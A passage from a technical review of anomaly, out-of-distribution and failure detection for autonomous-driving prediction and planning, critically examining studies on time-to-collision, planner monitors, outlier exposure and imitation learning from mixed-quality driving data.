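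They tested both on the Shifts dataset, with dry Moscow traffic as the familiar conditions. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the dataset's new cities and bad weather. It also gives the area under the error curve, which Marvi and colleagues used too, to measure how well a score ranks forecasts by error (smaller is better).

| Score | AUROC for unfamiliar conditions | Area under the error curve |
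|---|---|---|
| Density of the codes | 56.8% | 0.440 |
| Learned error | 52.3% | 0.232 |
| Likelihood under the forecast's own mixture | 50.3% | 0.244 |
| Random ranking | 50% | 0.536 |
| Perfect ranking | 100% | 0.190 |

The learned error's ranking is 88 per cent of the way from random to perfect, and the density score's is 28 per cent. The density score is better at detecting unfamiliar conditions, though every method performed badly on that test. It also benefited from development data that included labelled unfamiliar scenes, because the team chose six components as the number that gave the highest AUROC on that data.

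The result supports Oh and colleagues in one respect, since no single score did well at both tasks. But R3 separates bad driving by the ego driver from trouble around the car, whereas this test separates unfamiliar conditions from forecasts that are likely to be wrong. Rain in Tel Aviv is not a dangerous manoeuvre, so neither column shows how well the scores would catch a cut-in.

For a safety monitor, the most useful figures may be those for the unfamiliar scenes alone, where the learned error had an area of 0.272 and the density score had 0.462. Even in the conditions the density score is meant to flag, the learned error predicted much better which forecasts would fail. Average forecast error rose only from 1.03 metres in familiar conditions to 1.23 metres in unfamiliar ones, so most unfamiliar scenes cannot have been much harder than usual.

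Running both modules added 0.14 milliseconds, about 5 per cent, to the predictor's computing time, so computing time is no reason to choose between them. But Wiederer and colleagues, like the R3 team, did not merge the scores, and they do not say how a planner should use them.

### Adding up evidence over time

More recent work on trajectory prediction combines evidence over time instead of across methods. Guo and Su argue that judging frames one at a time suits image classification better than traffic, where small forecast errors can accumulate as road users interact. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) bases its detector on the cumulative sum (CUSUM), a standard method for detecting changes in a process. The detector needs only the prediction residuals, not the predictor's internals or an uncertainty estimate.

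A simplified version keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero. Each frame, it adds the residual minus an allowance. Suppose the allowance is 0.5 metres and the alarm threshold is 3 metres. Residuals of 0.7 metres add 0.2 metres per frame and reach the threshold after fifteen frames, or 1.5 seconds at ten frames per second, even though each residual is small. A single residual of 2 metres adds 1.5 metres, which does not trigger the alarm on its own.

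Busy traffic can produce residuals of 0.7 metres all day, much like the high-error mode that Guo and Su count as normal. The errors drop again once a car has merged onto a highway and the traffic around it is flowing steadily. The 2025 method therefore tracks the current mode and compares each error with what is usual for that mode.

This kind of detector should catch lasting changes better than sudden ones, so it is a poor substitute for a single-frame score in the motorway cut-in, where 1.5 seconds is too long to wait.

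## Does a high score mean that the situation is dangerous?

A high anomaly or uncertainty score indicates danger only if the rare or confusing moments on the road are also the ones in which people are likely to get hurt, because neither score takes harm into account.

### Usual, unusual, safe and dangerous

| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | Following a lorry at forty metres | Tailgating, on a road where most drivers tailgate |
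| **Unusual** | Driving slowly behind a parade float | A car cutting in eight metres ahead and braking |

A perfect OOD score handles the lorry and the cut-in correctly. It misses the tailgater because the training recordings are full of tailgating, and it flags the parade float because they contain no floats. Better training would not fix these errors, because a model that learns this traffic more accurately will score the tailgating as more normal and the float as more unusual.

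Suppose that a share *m* of dangerous moments are usual and a share *u* of safe moments are unusual. A detector that sorts usual from unusual without a single error, and does nothing else, then has an AUROC for danger of

*AUROC = 1 − (m + u) / 2*

With *m* = 0.4 and *u* = 0.1, that is 0.75. Both shares depend on the training data. Deleting tailgaters from the recordings lowers *m*, and adding cut-ins raises it, so recordings that improve the driving can also weaken the alarm.

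### Time-to-collision and its blind spots

Checking whether unusual moments are dangerous requires a separate measure of danger. Crashes are too rare to provide one. *hia-gat* (2026), which predicts conflicts on freeways, notes that crash records there are rare and thinly spread. *HERMES* (2026), a similar study of junctions with traffic lights, points out that waiting for police reports delays any remedy until after people have been harmed. Both use surrogate safety measures, which are physical quantities that stand in for crash risk.

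The best known is time-to-collision (TTC), the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their current speed and path. For one car following another it is

*TTC = gap / closing speed*

A car that is 20 metres behind another and 10 m/s faster has a TTC of 2 seconds. *Addressing unobserved heterogeneity at road user level* (2022) uses the common thresholds of 3 seconds for a slight conflict and 1.5 seconds for a severe one. The 1.5-second threshold also appears in *A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment* (2020), which takes it from a US Federal Highway Administration safety model.

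Time-to-collision (TTC) is defined only when the gap between two cars is closing. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) points out that a pair of cars therefore counts as safe under TTC whenever the follower is no faster than the leader, however small the gap. A driver eight metres behind another car, with both at 100 km/h, counts as safe for as long as the speeds stay equal. If the leader then brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower does not react, TTC drops below 1.5 seconds 0.56 seconds after the braking starts, and the cars collide 0.85 seconds later.

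Time headway applies to this case. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) defines it as the time between the two vehicles passing the same point, and notes that a driver with a short headway may fail to react to sudden braking. The tailgater's headway, measured between front bumpers, is 0.45 seconds if the vehicle in front is 4.5 metres long.

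The usual formula also covers only movement along one lane, so it leaves out sideswipes, which *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025) addresses. *HERMES* reports that road users at city junctions turn, yield and brake so often that the assumption of constant speed and direction regularly fails.

TTC can flag safe driving too. If a driver brakes at a steady 3 m/s² and stops two metres behind a stationary queue, the remaining gap at speed *v* (in m/s) is *v²/6 + 2* metres, so TTC is *v/6 + 2/v* seconds. It falls below 1.5 seconds when the car slows to about 27 km/h and reaches a minimum of about 1.2 seconds, even though most passengers would call this a normal stop.

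*Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (2023) reviews several alternatives to TTC. The deceleration rate to avoid a crash is the gentlest braking that would prevent the collision. For a leader at constant speed, it equals the squared closing speed divided by twice the gap. A 20-metre gap closing at 10 m/s and a 2-metre gap closing at 1 m/s both have a TTC of 2 seconds, but the first requires braking at 2.5 m/s² and the second only 0.25 m/s². Post-encroachment time is the time between one vehicle leaving a point where paths cross and the other arriving there. It needs no assumption about speed or direction, but it is known only once both vehicles have passed, so it is more useful for studying a junction than for giving warnings on the road. DeltaV estimates the change in velocity in an impact, which indicates how severe the crash would be.

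### Are unusual freeway scenes riskier?

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (Lyu, Fu and Bayen, 2026) compared an anomaly score with several of these measures. The Berkeley team took vehicle tracks recorded on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101 from NGSIM, a public dataset, and cut them into 28,982 five-second scenes, each containing one central vehicle and up to six neighbours.

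Lyu and colleagues used a transformer, a network that learns which parts of its input are relevant to one another, to forecast the second half of each scene from the first. The residual for each vehicle and time step was the position error plus half the speed error. To score the whole scene, they tried the largest residual, the mean and two compromises between them, then passed the result to an isolation forest.

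They had no labels for danger, so they calculated rank correlations between the anomaly scores and five physical measures. A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities put the scenes in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. A danger detector's scores should correlate positively with the measures in the first three rows below and negatively with those in the last two.

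| Physical measure | Score from largest residual | Score from mean residual |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh closing ratio | 0.312 | 0.088 |
| Variation in relative speed | 0.298 | 0.194 |
| Sideways movement | 0.139 | 0.156 |
| Smallest gap | −0.162 | −0.120 |
| Smallest TTC | −0.235 | −0.085 |

The correlations all have the expected sign, but they are weak. If the scores followed bell curves, a correlation of −0.235 would mean that the scene with the higher anomaly score had the smaller TTC in about 58 per cent of random pairs. For harsh closing, the figure would be about 61 per cent. The two strongest correlations are the least surprising, because an abrupt change of speed directly increases the forecast error, whether or not anyone is in danger.

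Lyu and colleagues call the agreement moderate and say they expected this, since the physical measures mostly describe two vehicles at a time and cannot represent complex interactions. That may be correct, but weak correlations can't simply be attributed to the measures if strong ones would have counted as evidence for the detector.

The flagged scenes seem to be stronger evidence that a high score means danger. The detector was set to treat 15 per cent of scenes as anomalous, and it flagged 2,832. Of these, 1,932 (68 per cent) had a TTC below 1.5 seconds at some point. The detector probably scored about 18,900 scenes in total, of which about 19 per cent fell below that limit. A flagged scene was therefore almost four times as likely as an average one to have a short TTC.

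A rough calculation reconciles this with the weak correlation. The difference between flagged and unflagged scenes would by itself produce a rank correlation of about −0.22, close to the reported −0.235. So the score seems to contain useful information about TTC at the top of the ranking and very little below the cut-off. (About 18,900 scenes is also far more than the 8,700 or so held out from training. The detector probably scored many scenes on which the predictor had trained, where residuals tend to be smaller.)

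### What 388 extra anomalies can show

Much of the argument for the Berkeley method rests on 388 scenes that it flagged and both baselines missed. One baseline flagged every scene with a TTC below 1.5 seconds. The other was an isolation forest given the smallest TTC, the smallest distance, the largest speed difference and the largest acceleration. Lyu and colleagues describe the extra scenes as subtle risks. In the one they show, a car drifts sideways and the car behind it brakes abruptly, but TTC stays above the limit.

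The example is plausible, and it fits a known blind spot of TTC. But without danger labels, the other 387 could be risky, odd but harmless, or recording errors. Lyu and colleagues removed scenes in which a vehicle jumped more than 10 metres between frames. That threshold corresponds to 360 km/h at ten frames per second, so a three-metre tracking error would pass the filter. One such error could determine the scene's score, because the score is the largest residual.

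The TTC rule also flagged 1,575 scenes that the residual method did not. The other baseline can have flagged at most 610 of them, so TTC alone flagged at least 965. Some of those are probably normal stops in slow traffic, but by the reasoning applied to the 388, all of them would count as risks that the residual method missed. People could check how often the flagged scenes were dangerous by watching a random sample from each group, mixed with unflagged scenes, without knowing which method, if any, had flagged each one.

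Lyu and colleagues also sorted the flagged scenes into four groups by the size and variation of the forecast errors. They named the groups car-following instability, sudden acceleration or braking, mild lateral deviation and abrupt lateral manoeuvre. The groups help an engineer find similar scenes, but a sharp lane change into an empty lane could produce the same error pattern as one that forces another driver to brake.

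The study's other main result is that the ranking is stable. Lyu and colleagues ran the isolation forest with its "contamination", the expected share of anomalies, set to 10, 15 and 20 per cent. The rankings agreed almost perfectly, with a Kendall's tau (a measure of rank agreement) of 0.97 to 0.99. However, as Lyu and colleagues explain, contamination determines the threshold for calling a scene anomalous. Moving that threshold does not change the order of the scenes. With the same random trees, tau would be exactly 1 even for a worthless score, so the small departures from 1 probably come from randomness in building the forest.

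Retraining the transformer from a new random start, or on a different part of the traffic, would test whether the same scenes still score highest, which they might not. If they did, they would be unusual in the traffic and not just for one trained network.

### An audit of monitors for a planner

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether a monitor can predict failures of the ego vehicle's planner, rather than errors in forecasting other vehicles. They studied VAD, an end-to-end system that turns camera images into a path of six points over the next three seconds. The test used 5,119 frames from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded city driving.

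A frame counted as a failure if VAD's path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's, or if it hit a road user whom the human's path avoided. This happened in 31 per cent of frames. The monitors differed in the information they received:

| Information | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the front camera image | Density (novelty) | 0.500 |
| Features of VAD's view from above | Density (novelty) | 0.526 |
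| Ego state and driving command | Trained on failures | 0.753 |
| VAD's internal planning features | Trained on failures | 0.844 |
| Ego state, command and planned path | Trained on failures | 0.900 |
| All of the above except the camera image and view from above | Trained on failures | 0.890 |

The novelty of the camera image predicted failure no better than chance. A supervised probe, a small network trained on examples of VAD's successes and failures, did much better using the planner's 512 internal features. A monitor that used only 24 numbers did better still: the ego vehicle's state, the command (such as "turn left") and the coordinates of the planned path. All of these are available without looking inside the network. Adding the internal features did not improve the monitor.

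Two choices in the study make the novelty result less certain. Advani and colleagues averaged each image feature over the whole picture before measuring novelty, which removes most of the information about where things are. An image of a car eight metres ahead and one of a car eighty metres ahead could have similar averages. The test frames also came from the same dataset as the training frames, so few may have been unfamiliar.

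Novelty did better in the audit's other experiment, which used LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from camera images. The network's features kept some information about position, and unfamiliar scenes tended to produce worse maps. The novelty of the features had an AUROC of up to 0.729 for large map errors. A supervised probe reached 0.780, and a monitor that received only the finished map did best, at 0.825.

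### What counts as a failure?

The audit's 0.900 is for predicting disagreement with a human driver, which is often harmless. If the human drives at 20 m/s and VAD plans the same route 6 per cent slower, the two paths are 2.1 metres apart on average over the six points. The audit counts this as a failure, although driving slightly slower may be safe. Such timing differences were common. After three seconds, VAD was more than a metre ahead of or behind the human in 79 per cent of the frames examined, and more than a metre to one side in 32 per cent.

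A given percentage error in speed also produces a larger distance when the car is moving fast. The 24-number monitor receives the speed, so it can probably predict many failures without information about the traffic.

Advani and colleagues noticed the related problem that their monitor receives the path used to calculate the failure. They therefore tested it on events that depend on information it does not receive, such as the positions of other road users and the edges of the road.

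| Failure | Planning features | State, command and path | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 m to one side of the human's path | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final direction more than 10° off | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Touching the edge of the road | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Passing within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not given |

The last row is the closest to the dangers a driver would worry about, and the monitors perform worst on it. A third monitor, which received VAD's features for up to 32 nearby road users, scored 0.697. It is odd that these features help no more than the ego vehicle's own speed and path. Perhaps VAD already steers around the road users it has detected properly, so the close passes that remain involve the ones its features describe badly. Or the label may be too broad, because it covers every plan that passes within a metre of a vehicle or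 pedestrian. It may therefore include slow driving past parked cars, where the human driver came just as close.

### Turning and driving straight

Another reason the high scores for the final direction are misleading is that a monitor can do well just by detecting turns. VAD's direction was often wrong in turns but rarely on straight roads, and the driving command alone scored 0.795. Among strongly curved paths, where most of these failures happened, every monitor performed close to chance.

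This effect can be large. Suppose, for example, that 80 per cent of frames are straight driving, with a 2 per cent failure rate, and 20 per cent are turns, with a 50 per cent failure rate. About 86 per cent of the failures then occur in turns, but only 11 per cent of the successes do. A monitor that outputs 1 for a turn and 0 otherwise has an AUROC of 0.87, yet it gives successful and failed turns the same score, so a car that relied on it would receive an alarm on every turn.

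The sideways error has the same weakness to a lesser degree. It counted as a failure in 25 per cent of nearly straight frames and 53 per cent of strongly curved ones, and the best AUROC among the strongly curved frames dropped to about 0.70. The R3 recordings had a similar problem, since a detector could get part of its score by recognising the test track.

The whole VAD experiment was also open-loop, meaning that the planner's output never moved the car. VAD proposed a path at each frame, but the recording continued with the human's driving and the other road users' original movements. If VAD had been driving, a cyclist it passed closely might have braked, and VAD might have corrected itself half a second later or drifted further from the human's path with each decision. Advani and colleagues therefore treat close passes, contact with the road edge and collisions as stand-ins for what would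 happen if VAD controlled the car.

### Errors that matter to the planner

A forecast can be badly wrong without consequences. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neighbouring car that the software predicts will stay in its lane. The error is dangerous if the car turns into the ego vehicle's lane, but an error just as large in metres leaves the ego vehicle more room than predicted if the car turns away.

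Their detector measures errors by the planner's cost, which rises when a plan is less safe or less comfortable. The cost includes time-to-collision and the distance to other road users, so the surrogate measures enter the score directly. The predictor generates many possible futures for each neighbour, and the planner calculates the cost of each. When the predicted moment arrives, the detector calculates the actual cost and raises an alarm if it is higher than all, or nearly all, of the predicted costs. In the example, only the dangerous error causes an alarm, because the turn towards the ego vehicle raises the cost and the turn away lowers it.

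Farid and colleagues tested this on 260 driving scenarios from nuPlan, a motion-planning dataset that can simulate other drivers' reactions. They labelled prediction errors as harmful or harmless from plots of the predicted and actual paths, without using the costs. About 3.5 per cent of the 2,568 prediction windows contained a harmful error.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Actual cost compared with predicted costs | 0.946 |
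| Best earlier test for rising costs | 0.932 |
| Time-to-collision | 0.864 |
| Whether a hostile driver could force a collision | 0.862 |
| Likelihood of the neighbour's movement | 0.693 |

The likelihood detector is the closest to a pure OOD score, because it flags any movement to which the predictor assigned a low probability. It performed worst, well behind TTC, which involves no learning. On a separate set of human drives without collisions, it flagged 58.5 per cent of the windows, while TTC flagged 17.4 per cent and the new detector flagged between 5 and 7 per cent. Farid and colleagues chose the thresholds for likelihood and TTC by hand, and stricter ones would have flagged fewer windows. The new detector did only slightly better than the earlier cost-based test, so most of the improvement seems to come from measuring cost at all.

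The new detector also has a mathematical guarantee about false alarms. Suppose an anomaly is a cost in the top 5 per cent of the range that the predictor considered possible, and the alarm goes off only when the actual cost is at least as high as all 59 sampled costs. A false alarm can then happen only if none of the 59 samples came from the top 5 per cent, and the probability of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85 per cent.

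But "false" here is defined by the predicted costs, and people judge danger differently. Farid and colleagues set the detector to miss, in theory, at most 5 per cent of anomalies, but it missed 13.9 per cent of the errors that they had labelled as harmful. They attribute the gap to the difference between a cost in the top 5 per cent and what a person would call an anomaly, and partly to the small number of harmful cases.

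The method flags only harmful surprises, so it raises no alarm for the parade float. Like a prediction residual, though, it misses danger that the predictor forecast, such as when a car tailgates a lorry that is holding a steady speed eight metres ahead.

End-to-end planners such as VAD incur a penalty during training when a planned path would hit something. RiskMonitor, a system from 2025, learns to estimate this penalty from the planner's internal features for the ego vehicle's plan and for the motion of other road users. While the car drives, it uses the estimate as a collision risk. In tests, it could detect collisions in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that rebuilds dangerous scenes from real camera images and in which the planner's decisions change what happens next.

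Advani and colleagues call RiskMonitor the closest precedent for their own probe of VAD. Their results suggest a further test in NeuroNCAP, the simulator used for RiskMonitor: give a simple monitor the ego vehicle's speed and planned path, and measure how much the planner's internal features add. Their audit cannot predict the result, because in NeuroNCAP the planner's decisions affect what happens next, and the staged near-collisions may depend more on nearby road users than ordinary city driving does.

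### Checking the scene and the plan together

*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines an OOD score for the scene with an estimate of whether the plan will go wrong. It classifies a situation as safe only if the scene is familiar and the planner's decision is certain. Both checks are needed because a familiar scene, such as a crowded left turn, can still end in a collision, and the planner can be confident but wrong at an unfamiliar crossing.

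The OOD part uses flow matching, a technique from image generation. A network learns to transform simple random numbers step by step into the codes that a planner produces for familiar scenes. Running these steps backwards on a new scene's code gives an estimate of how likely that code is. The other part estimates the risk of the ego vehicle being at fault in a collision and the risk of it leaving the drivable area. Its training labels come from the distance between the planned path and the nearest obstacle or road edge. Both parts also use the planner's confidence.

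The tests used nuPlan, which divides driving into 73 scenario types. Wang and colleagues trained four planners on the more common half of the types, which make up 95 per cent of the data, and treated the rest as out-of-distribution. When simulated traffic reacted to the ego vehicle, the OOD score recognised the rare types with an average AUROC of 82.1 per cent, compared with 75.7 per cent for the best alternative. The risk estimates reached an AUROC of 75.7 per cent for at-fault collisions and 79.5 per cent for leaving the drivable area, each at least ten points higher than a score based on the planner's confidence.

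Those last two figures are good evidence for a task-specific monitor, because they concern events that happened in simulation while the planner was in control. The main result for the combined system is harder to interpret. The system caught 90.5 per cent of "potential unsafe scenarios", compared with 55.3 and 65.7 per cent for two alternatives. But Wang and colleagues count every rare scenario as potentially unsafe, even if the planner drove through it without a violation. Flagging a parade float would therefore count as a correct detection even if the planner handled it safely. Rare scenarios without a violation account for 10.7 of the 90.5 percentage points.

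Familiar scenes with a violation account for 1.2 points. The remaining 78.6 come from rare scenes with a violation, which suggests that the unfamiliar types were difficult for these planners. How much more difficult they were depends on how often the same planners failed in familiar scenes. The comparison also uses only recall, so a monitor that flagged every scene would have scored 100 per cent.

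Alternatively, a system can let unfamiliarity change its safety check without treating it as a danger in itself. *Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors* describes a monitor that predicts which areas surrounding road users could plausibly reach and checks whether the ego vehicle's plan enters any of them. If the predictor has recently been inaccurate, as it might be in an unfamiliar place, the monitor adjusts how conservatively it sets those areas. Behind a parade float that moves unexpectedly, the monitor could enlarge the area around the float, but it would flag the plan only if the ego vehicle was about to drive into that area.

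## Does a detector need recordings of dangerous driving?

An engineer can train a detector of unusual driving without any recordings of dangerous driving. In the R3 study, Oh and colleagues trained both detectors only on expert driving. But they needed recordings of staged dangerous driving to find out what the detectors caught. From the expert recordings alone, they could not have known that reconstruction error is lower for weaving than for normal driving.

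Researchers use abnormal demonstrations in five ways:

| Use | What the recordings contribute | Can an engineer do without them? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the driving model | Examples of what to avoid | Yes, but the model learns little about states near danger |
| Training the detector | Labelled examples of danger | Yes |
| Setting the detector | The direction of the score and the alarm threshold | Partly |
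| Testing the detector | The share of dangers it catches | No |
| Cleaning the "expert" data | A pattern for finding bad driving in it | Partly |

Recordings of normal driving are enough to set a threshold that limits false alarms, as Grewal and colleagues did, but the detector could still miss most dangerous moments if their scores also fall below that threshold.

Testing a detector takes many recordings. R3 has 30 recordings of dangerous overtaking. A detector that catches 90 per cent of such manoeuvres would catch all 30 about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰), so a perfect result would be good evidence only that the true share is above 90 per cent. For failed lane keeping at the crossroad, R3 has eight recordings, and a detector that catches 70 per cent of these failures would catch all eight about 6 per cent of the time.

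A detector can't be tested fairly on recordings used to choose its settings. Wiederer and colleagues tuned a one-class support vector machine on part of their test data, so its results have this weakness.

### Teaching the driving model what to avoid

Oh and colleagues want abnormal data for the driving model as well as for the detector. They argue that a model trained by imitation cannot outperform the drivers it imitates, and that without abnormal demonstrations it may be vulnerable in situations it has never encountered. The R3 experiment does not test these claims, because no model drives the car, so the evidence for them comes from earlier work in the same laboratory.

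Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *MixGAIL*, extended generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, a network called the discriminator learns to tell the driving model's state-action pairs from the expert's, and the driving model earns more reward when its pairs look like the expert's. MixGAIL adds a second reward:

*r(s, a) = −ln D(s, a) + η × CoR(s)*

Here *D* is the discriminator's output, which is close to 1 for pairs that look like the model's own, and *η* is a weight that shrinks during training. The "constraint reward", CoR, compares the state's distance from the expert recordings, *d_E*, with its distance from the bad ones, *d_N*. With the formula's sharpness setting at 1, it simplifies to

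*CoR = (1 + d_N) / (2 + d_E + d_N)*

A state at distance 1 from the expert recordings and 3 from the bad ones gets 0.67, and a state with those distances swapped gets 0.33. The extra reward matters most early in training. If the model has never reached a corner, the discriminator has not learned to penalise cornering too fast, but the bad recordings already include crashes in corners.

In the TORCS racing simulator, GAIL trained on 48,798 expert pairs, while MixGAIL trained on about half as many plus 24,339 pairs from a poorly trained driving program. MixGAIL reached 95 per cent of the expert's performance after 2.65 million training steps, compared with 3.66 million for GAIL, although the two finished with similar scores. On a small radio-controlled car, MixGAIL reached 97 per cent of the expert's performance and GAIL 80 per cent, averaged over four trials. A modest number of bad examples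 seems to be enough, since in a separate test MixGAIL needed 2.76 million steps when a fifth of the data was bad and 2.75 million when half of it was.

The distances in CoR are root-mean-square averages over all the recorded states, which can make bad states harder to distinguish from expert ones. Suppose the state is only the car's offset from the lane centre. The experts are 0.2 metres to either side, and half the bad recordings end 2 metres to the left and half 2 metres to the right. CoR is then 0.71 at the lane centre and 0.56 at the position of a recorded crash. The reward falls, as it should, but it stays above 0.5, the value that is supposed to separate expert states from bad ones, because the crashes on the far side raise the average distance to the bad states.

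CoR also ignores the action. This suits a racing car alone on a track, because its own driving put it in the bad state. In the motorway cut-in, however, another driver created the bad state, and an ego driver who brakes well in response is worth imitating. Before a method like MixGAIL could use R3, someone would have to label the ego vehicle's actions separately from the danger around it.

Even on an empty track, recordings of good and bad driving overlap. If both contain the same state-action pair, a model that learns directly from both is trained both to copy the pair and to avoid it. Lee and colleagues built such a model to compare with MixGAIL. It learned almost as fast but ended with a lower score, 0.975 against 1.015.

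Choi, Lee and Oh, in *Robust Learning from Demonstration Using Leveraged Gaussian Processes and Sparse-Constrained Optimization*, gave each demonstration a "leverage" *γ* between −1 and +1. A Gaussian process predicts an action from the recorded actions in similar situations, and a function called the kernel measures the similarity. The leveraged version multiplies an ordinary kernel *k* by a factor that depends on the two leverages:

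*k_lev = cos(π/2 × (γᵢ − γⱼ)) × k(xᵢ, xⱼ)*

Predictions use a leverage of +1, so a demonstration with leverage +1 counts fully, one with leverage 0 has no effect, and one with leverage −1 pushes the prediction in the opposite direction. If the only demonstration in some situation is a bad driver swerving left at 0.3 rad/s, the method would predict a swerve to the right at nearly 0.3 rad/s, which could be just as dangerous.

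When the method estimates the leverages itself, it keeps them between 0 and 1, so it can at most ignore a bad demonstration. It looks for the leverages that make the recordings most probable. A penalty keeps most leverages at 1, on the assumption that few demonstrations are bad. That assumption fails if most of the drivers tailgate, because the careful drivers then become the outliers. In a simulated navigation task with 50 short paths, the method outperformed the alternatives once 5 per cent of the paths were bad. The later version that the R3 study cites, *Robust Learning from Demonstrations with Mixed Qualities Using Leveraged Gaussian Processes* by Choi, Lee and Oh, also uses a sparsity constraint.

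Both lines of work have mostly used artificial bad driving. A half-trained program skids and hits walls, so it is a poor model of an impatient commuter. *AWLS* (2026), a study of robot hands, added noise to an expert's actions, as the TRAP study did. It cautions that such noise imitates clumsy execution but not the structured mistakes of real people, such as hesitating or taking an indirect path. Noise is also a poor imitation of tailgating, which a driver chooses to do and carries out smoothly.

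### Training a detector on known dangers

The simplest way to use abnormal recordings is to train a classifier to separate them from normal ones. Ji and colleagues decided against this for Xen. They argue that recordings of traffic anomalies are risky and expensive to collect, that the anomalies vary too much for any collection to be sufficient, and that new kinds can always occur.

*Outlier exposure* is a compromise. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, kept the detector's usual training on normal data and added a second task on a set of outliers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the general loss, which in simpler notation is

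*L = average of L_normal over normal data + λ × average of L_outlier over outliers*

The second term penalises the detector for treating outliers as normal, and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty. For a classifier, the term pushes the output on outliers towards equal probabilities for every class. For an autoencoder, an engineer could add a penalty whenever the reconstruction error on an outlier is below some target, such as 20. In the earlier invented example, a safe merge had an error of 17.8 and a cut-in had 13.2, which is 6.8 below that target. With *λ* = 0.5, the loss on these two scenes is 17.8 + 0.5 × 6.8 = 21.2. Training can reduce this loss by reconstructing the merge better or the cut-in worse, and either change helps correct the ranking.

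In tests on images and text, Hendrycks and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved the detection of anomalies that were not in the outlier set. Their outliers were easy to collect because diverse images and text are abundant. Recordings of dangerous driving are scarce, so a driving detector would have to learn from a narrow sample.

Several studies suggest that training on a narrow sample of anomalies can harm a detector. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) compares two ways of using outliers on an artificial two-dimensional dataset. An ordinary classifier worked well when the outliers represented all the anomalies, but generalised poorly when they came from only one side of the normal data. A method that also learned a compact region around the normal data worked in both cases. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) reports a similar problem with coloured digits. The normal data were red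 digits and the digit one in any colour, and the classifier's training anomalies were all blue. To see what the classifier had learned, the researchers generated versions of anomalies, altered so that the classifier would accept them as normal. The altered versions of a blue zero looked roughly like normal digits, but those of a cyan five or a yellow eight did not, which suggests that the classifier had mainly learned to detect blue.

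*Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021) found that training on labelled anomalies that resembled normal data improved the detection of similar anomalies but could greatly worsen the detection of different ones. Training on labelled anomalies was more useful when they were unlike normal data.

Wrong-way driving is unlike normal traffic, at least for a detector that receives the lane directions, but the start of a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre is almost identical to the start of a safe one. Training on recordings of dangerous overtaking could therefore distort the boundary between normal and anomalous driving and make the detector worse at catching other dangers, such as drifting. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* adds that outlier exposure works poorly when normal data are very diverse or the anomalies are subtle, and both are often true of traffic.

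The results from driving itself are more favourable to labels. In the audit of the VAD planner, a probe trained on failures did far better than the novelty scores, but it was tested on the same kind of failures. TRAP is a better test of generalisation, because its training labels marked only how each drive ended, while it was tested on detecting behaviours such as tailgating. It detected most of the abnormal drives, although the same behaviours had presumably preceded many of the crashes in its training data.

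I think the objection rules out relying on a classifier alone, but not using labels. R3 would allow a more direct test. An engineer could train one detector with every staged danger except near-collisions and another with no staged dangers, then compare how well they detect near-collisions. Because R3's straight-road categories overlap, the training data would have to exclude every recording that contains a near-collision, whatever else it shows.

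### When the experts drive badly

A detector that learns only from "expert" driving depends on how safely the experts drive. Suppose that safe drivers' headways follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, and that tailgaters' headways follow one with a mean of 0.6 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.15 seconds. A density detector that has learned the mixture of the two perfectly gives the following scores, which are negative log-likelihoods, so a higher score means a more unusual headway.

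| Share of tailgating in the training data | Score for tailgating at 0.6 s | Score for a cautious driver at 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| 1 per cent | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 10 per cent | 1.3 | 3.2 |

If tailgating makes up one per cent of the training data, most of the difference between the anomaly scores of the tailgater and the cautious driver disappears. At ten per cent, the cautious driver scores as more anomalous than the tailgater, so any threshold that catches the tailgater also flags the cautious driver. The detector learns tailgating easily because tailgaters all keep roughly the same distance. The same share of bad driving in many different forms would distort the scores less.

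One remedy is to start from a small set of checked recordings. In *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning with Mixed Qualities of Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained a variational autoencoder on such a set and used it to reconstruct a much larger unlabelled collection. They gave each unlabelled state a weight, from 1 for the smallest reconstruction error to 0 for the largest. The driving model then learned from all the data, with the weights determining which states to seek and which to avoid.

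The test used TORCS again, with 48,000 unlabelled pairs, half from a good driving program and half from a poorly trained one. The table gives the final performance, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Checked expert pairs | GAIL, checked pairs only | Checked pairs plus weighted unlabelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.263 | 0.055 |
| 300 | 0.370 | 0.605 |
| 600 | 0.637 | 0.795 |
| 1,200 | 0.768 | 0.871 |

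GAIL scored 0.768 with the 1,200 checked pairs alone, but 0.564 when it also treated the unlabelled pairs as expert driving, because the 24,000 good pairs among them did not make up for the 24,000 bad ones. Weighting helped with 300 or more checked pairs, but with 100 the autoencoder apparently had too little good driving to learn from to recognise more of it. Weights based on an MDN's total variance gave 0.873 with 1,200 checked pairs, so uncertainty estimation and anomaly detection worked equally well here. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

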